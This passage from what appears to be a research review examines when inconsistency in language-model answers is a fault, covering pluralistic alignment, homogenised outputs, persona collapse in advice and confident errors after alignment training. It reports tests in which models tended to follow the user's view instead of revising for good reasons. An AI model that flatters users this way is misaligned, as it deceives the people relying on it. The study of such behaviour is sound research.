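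The contested pairs have to contrast the behaviour that the researchers want to settle. In the main experiment, each would set a balanced response against a partisan one of similar length and quality, with equal numbers on either side, and annotators would prefer balance 95% of the time. Two additions would test the other explanations, using 1,000 contested pairs in a total of 10,000:

- In one, both responses take the same stance and differ only in style, as in much of the standard data.
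- In the other, one response supports the proposal and one opposes it, and annotators split 55 to 45.

With five seeds each, these bring the total to 60 models.

The example set of 320 questions can serve as the test. The preference pairs should cover a random half of the contested topics in each subject, so that the other half appears only in the test. Testing 60 models at 9,600 replies each would produce 576,000 replies. The table shows what different explanations predict for brittleness on contested questions.

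| Explanation | More contested pairs, same total | More pairs overall, none contested | Contested topics absent from the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few relevant comparisons | Falls | Little change | Falls less than on covered topics |
| An unsettled character | Falls | Falls if the pairs reveal the character | Falls nearly as much as on covered topics |
| Fine-tuning sets the answer | Little change | Little change | Little change |
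| Annotators react to wording | Could rise | Little change | Little change |

For the last row, annotators must see the question in different wordings, so the researchers should record which wording each one saw. They can also compare seeds, because if thin data is the cause, any extra disagreement between seeds on the contested questions should shrink as coverage rises.

The researchers should treat each training run as one observation, because thousands of replies from one model can't show what a different run would have produced. Suppose between-wording variance has a standard deviation of 0.01 across runs with different seeds. With five runs in each condition, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 0.006, so it would need to be around 0.015 to be distinguishable from chance. Five runs per condition are therefore enough to detect a fall from 0.06 to 0.04, but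 detecting a fall to 0.05 would take more.

They also have to report within-prompt spread and between-wording shift separately, because preference optimisation may narrow sampling in every condition.

A first step that needs no new training would be to put the same questions to public checkpoints from the base, fine-tuning and preference stages of models such as OLMo 2. This would show at which stage between-wording shift rises or falls, though it wouldn't isolate the effect of the quantity of data. If the preference stage hardly changed the shift in several model families, the full experiment would be harder to justify.

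Researchers could also use the same trained models to test whether further training on checkable tasks makes contested answers less steady. They would take the models with no preference pairs and those with 100,000 pairs at 10% coverage, train both groups further on mathematics and code, and repeat the test. If contested answers became less steady only in the models with no preference pairs, preference data would seem to protect a model's behaviour during later training. If they became less steady in both groups, the later training would itself be a cause of brittleness.

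## Deciding which inconsistency is a fault

Consistency training could stop Model C from reversing its stance on euthanasia when the wording changes. But the same training could make a model write everyone the same poem, or comfort every user who asks for advice, including those who need to hear that they're wrong. Researchers have defended both stability and variation, so someone has to decide whether an inconsistency is a fault before a developer removes it.

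### The case for stable answers

One argument is that, in fairness, people who ask the same question should get the same help, however they word it. This counts against Model C more than Model B. Suppose 80% of lawyers and 20% of other people ask "Should the law permit euthanasia?", and the rest ask whether it should be legal. Model C would give the case against legalisation to 80% of lawyers and 20% of other people. Model B would give it to 40% of each group, so its answers would differ between users but not systematically between groups.

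Inconsistency also makes a model less predictable, and a company that puts an assistant in front of its customers needs to know what the assistant will tell them. Safety researchers have a reason to value a steady character too, since *The Assistant Axis* links drift from the default character to harmful behaviour. But a model could keep its character and still change its answer about a policy.

Stable answers also make reports of a model's values meaningful, whereas "Model C supports legalisation" is true for only two of the three wordings.

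In Moore and colleagues' comparison, people contradicted themselves more than the models did. It can still be reasonable to expect more consistency from a model, because an assistant answers far more questions than any one adviser. That scale also makes a consistently bad answer more harmful, because every user gets it. Fairness, predictability and meaningful reports don't settle which answer to make stable, since a model that always opposed legalisation would satisfy all three.

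### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that AI systems should reflect the range of human values. They consider disagreement among people to be information, whereas standard preference training fits a model to an average preference and treats disagreement as noise. They also argue that exposure to different ideas improves deliberation. They define three ways for a model to be pluralistic. The first is named after the Overton window, the range of views the public considers acceptable.

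| Kind | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable views | Model A, if its balanced replies leave out no reasonable view |
| Steerable | Adopts a perspective that someone specifies | A case for or against legalisation, on request |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Model B, if 60% of the population supports legalisation and 40% opposes it |

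Model B's random answers are what distributional pluralism requires for a population split 60 to 40. This is useful for piloting a survey, where a researcher would learn little from ten identical answers about how respondents will differ. It is much less useful to someone who wants advice and sees only one reply. For advice, Sorensen and colleagues suggest Overton pluralism, because a single answer may be arbitrary, while seeing several views encourages the user to deliberate. They accept that random variation is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and that distributional pluralism may not suit customer support.

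None of the three definitions supports Model C's behaviour. A user who writes "permit" instead of "legal" hasn't asked for a different perspective.

Sorensen and colleagues also found signs that training a model as an assistant reduces distributional pluralism. They measured the distance between models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions and those of people in the US, where 0 means identical distributions. After assistant training, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B, and it rose in nearly all their other comparisons. But a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model would set out several views in a longer reply. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that ordinary training is compatible with Overton pluralism, since longer replies typically include a few perspectives.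 *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model specifically to give replies with several perspectives.

An Overton model needs a list of reasonable views, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn list could create false balance. Their definition includes views that significant parts of the population hold, so without further restrictions a popular falsehood about vaccines might qualify. A distributional model needs a population to match. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this could be global users, a local community or experts, and that copying a population's opinions may reproduce its biases. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a training method meant to reflect varied preferences, but says a neutral answer is often safer on highly contested issues.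 It also warns that apparently neutral replies can hide bias in how they frame the question.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object that these definitions judge a model's replies as a set, but each user sees only the replies to their own messages. Suppose 60% of users support legalisation, 40% oppose it, and the model agrees with whoever is asking. Its replies will match the split among users, but no user will read a view they don't already hold. Vishwarupe and colleagues think disagreement should stay visible within a conversation, and that a model should revise its position because of new evidence or arguments, not because the user insists.

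The same distinction applied in the earlier example of follow-up questions, where Model H responded to reasons and Model J responded to pressure. In a small test on contested topics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to follow the user's view and scored poorly on revising their answers for good reasons. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to decide which reasons count as good.

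### Too little variety

Enforcing consistency is harder to justify for open-ended prompts, where models may already be too uniform. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. They chose 100 of these and had 25 models answer each one 50 times, at settings that allow plenty of randomness. To compare two replies, they converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were.

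When one model answered one prompt repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Random pairs from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this isn't a matched baseline. Two replies to the same prompt share a subject, so a fairer comparison would use fifty people's replies to that prompt. With a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61% of pairs were still above 0.8.

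Different models also gave similar replies, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The 25 models wrote 1,250 metaphors about time, which fell mainly into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared several phrases in their descriptions of a phone case. A user who switches to another assistant for a fresh idea may therefore get a similar one. The cause is unknown, though the models may share training data or have learned from one another's output.

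The models that developers use to score replies may make this worse. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and 25 human judgements for each of 500 pairs of replies, and compared these with scores from language models, reward models and judge models. The scores matched human ratings less well when replies were of similar quality and when annotators disagreed. If a reward model consistently scores one of two equally good poems higher, training will favour that kind of poem even though people don't.

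Some of this drop is statistical. If human ratings vary half as much within a subset and the judge's errors stay the same size, a correlation of 0.60 falls to 0.35. This weakens the finding about replies of similar quality. It probably also affects the finding about disagreement, since average ratings tend towards the middle of the scale when people disagree.

A model can be too consistent even when the user asks for something random. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) gave OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 fifteen tasks such as choosing a random digit. They used 100 lead-ins, some playful ("drum roll... your lucky number is:") and some formal. The base models' choices depended heavily on the lead-in. After supervised fine-tuning, this dependence almost disappeared, and later training mostly concentrated the choices on options that were already common.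 In their example, the most common digit was 7.

The fine-tuned models would score well on a test of between-wording shift, even though they choose 7 more often than the one time in ten expected of a random digit. The result also shows that fine-tuning removed sensitivity to wording before the models were trained on any preference data, but choosing a digit is very different from taking a stance on euthanasia.

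### The same approach to every problem

Good advisers change their approach to suit the problem. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, examined replies to 1,280 requests for advice on Reddit and sorted them into five personas:

- A Healer offers support and helps the person make their own decision.
- A Stoic challenges the person constructively.
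- A Technician gives neutral, practical help.
- An Enabler offers comfort but avoids the real problem.
- A Doomer criticises without offering a way forward.

A judge model classed 46% of the human replies as Healers, compared with 91 to 99.8% of replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Other judges found gaps of different sizes, but in the same direction. Kumar and colleagues call this narrowing persona collapse. On a larger set of situations, the Healer share for Olmo 3 7B rose from 27% in the base model to 70% after supervised fine-tuning and 74% in the finished assistant.

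These models could score as very consistent on a paraphrase test. To find the fault, an evaluator has to change the situation and check whether the advice changes too, as the clinical study in the first section did by reversing what patients wanted.

Training Olmo 3 to imitate human replies restored the variety but made the advice worse. When the human gave a Stoic reply, 57 to 68% of the imitations were Doomer replies. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each imitation model's replies above the default assistant's only about a quarter of the time, both for what the person seeking advice would want now and for what would help in the longer term.

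Kumar and colleagues then tried training on replies the model wrote itself. They selected the replies whose approach was closest to the human reply, then used reinforcement learning to improve the advice. In a second study, 159 people ranked this model above the default 49.5% of the time for immediate preference and 56.3% for longer-term help. They also rated it 0.21 points more harmful on a seven-point scale, although the judge models had predicted less harm.

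The default was the most consistent model and an imitation model was the most varied, so a developer who looked at only one of these qualities would have passed over the repaired model. Raters' immediate preferences were split almost equally between the default and the repaired model, even though they expected the repaired model to help more. It's still unclear which of the two gave better advice, because the raters were judging other people's problems and nobody measured what happened to those people.

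### Confident errors

A steady answer can also be wrong. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the assistants built from them, on 22,267 factual questions. They called a wrong answer a confident error if the model gave the answer's tokens an average probability of at least 95%. Each assistant made at least ten times as many confident errors as its base model. For Mistral 7B, the base model made 97 and the assistant made 1,366.

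The assistants also gave more confident answers that were right, so the raw counts make the problem look worse than it is. The share of Mistral's confident answers that were wrong still rose sharply, from 4% to 25%. Two people checked 500 of the assistants' confident errors and agreed that 98.6% were false.

The size of these effects is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Elsewhere it reports 63 and 1,630 confident errors for the same Mistral comparison. Its main results show lower accuracy in every assistant, but its breakdown by dataset shows higher accuracy in every assistant it covers. Both sets of results show at least a tenfold increase in confident errors, so the existence of an increase seems more reliable than its size. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but with a plain prompt the assistants still made about 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the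 base models.

When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to the questions behind these errors, 68.4% of the errors recurred as the same false answer. This rate is partly due to how they selected the errors, since a four-token answer with each token at the 95% threshold has a probability of 0.95⁴, or 81%. The recurrence still matters to anyone who treats agreement between answers as a sign of truth. Semantic entropy scored 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones for base models but only 0.51 for assistants, where 0.5 is chance.

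Confident errors rose at every training stage of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Huang and colleagues attribute part of this rise to the mathematics of DPO. If the comparisons always favour the same reply, widening the gap between the two replies always improves the fit, however large the gap already is.

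On a contested question, this could strengthen the effect of the accidental majorities described earlier. If annotators split 55 to 45, three comparisons will all favour the same side about 26% of the time, and DPO could then keep pushing the model towards that side. Limiting the gap may help. After eight passes over the same preference data, Mistral made 1,559 confident errors with a limit and 2,409 without one.

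### Four questions about a changed answer

Which differences matter depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) divides requests into eight types and specifies what can meaningfully differ in each. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can use different methods but should reach the same answer, while two riddles can differ in their creative elements. In a study with 22 people and 105 pairs of replies, judge models that used these types closely matched people's judgments of which replies were meaningfully different.

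That is good evidence about which differences people notice, but it doesn't show which ones they should want. For advice and opinions, replies differ meaningfully when they express different views. On euthanasia, a model could include those views together in every reply or give different users different views, and someone still has to decide which is better.

An evaluator can make that choice by asking four questions:

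1. What, if anything, changed in the prompt?
2. Should that change matter? New facts or a request for one side's best arguments should affect the answer, while a synonym or a code block usually shouldn't. The evaluator should decide this before reading the replies.
3. Did the substance change, or only the style?
4. What is at stake? A difference matters more if it could cause serious harm, or if the user has no way of noticing it.

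The same questions help when an answer stays the same but should have changed. The table applies them to four requests.

| Request | What can vary | What should stay the same | Desired behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a poem about a goldfish." | Ideas, form and tone | The subject and any instructions | Variation |
| "Should euthanasia be legal?" | Examples, order and tone | The main views and the facts | A stable balanced answer |
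| "Should I have the operation or wait?" | Tone and amount of detail | The advice for a patient with the same condition and priorities | A stable recommendation |
| "Would you rather write code or poetry?" | Wording | The account of how reliable the answer is | A stable balanced answer |

The poem's substance should vary between attempts even when the prompt stays the same, and one odd attempt does little harm. If nine poems out of ten compare the bowl to a prison, the model is too consistent, even if the wording differs each time. But if the user asks for a shorter last verse, the model should leave the rest of the poem unchanged.

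A model's answers about euthanasia matter because many people ask. A stable partisan answer would push all of them in the same direction, while random partisan answers would push each of them arbitrarily. A balanced answer avoids both, and a user who wants the best case for one side can still ask for it. The evaluator should check whether one side regularly gets more space or the last word. Checking other tasks also helps, since models that were neutral when answering sometimes took sides when judging.

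For the medical question, suppose trials haven't shown whether surgery or regular check-ups helps patients live longer. Surgery has more side effects, while check-ups mean years of uncertainty. The model should explain this every time, ask what matters most to the patient, and make the same recommendation to patients with the same condition and priorities. A patient who cares most about avoiding side effects may reasonably get different advice from one who can't bear the uncertainty. If the model departs from its usual recommendation 3% of the time, as in the clinical retest in the first section, about 30 out of 1,000 identical patients will get the other advice. A doctor still needs to check the usual recommendation against the evidence, because it could be a confident error.

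The question about the model's own preferences is the hardest, because nobody knows how to check the answer. In Tagliabue and Dung's experiment, Claude Opus 4 rated its wellbeing higher when it had to reply in a code block, which suggests such reports can be unreliable. A developer could train the model to say in every format that it prefers poetry, but then an evaluator couldn't tell whether the model had that preference or had only learned to state it.

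It would be better to train the model to explain consistently why its answer may be unreliable, and to leave the choice between code and poetry untrained. If the model still chose poetry when the wording and format changed, and when doing so meant giving something up, that would be some reason to take its preference seriously. If its choice kept changing, the evaluator should report that too, because people may use these answers to decide how to treat AI systems.
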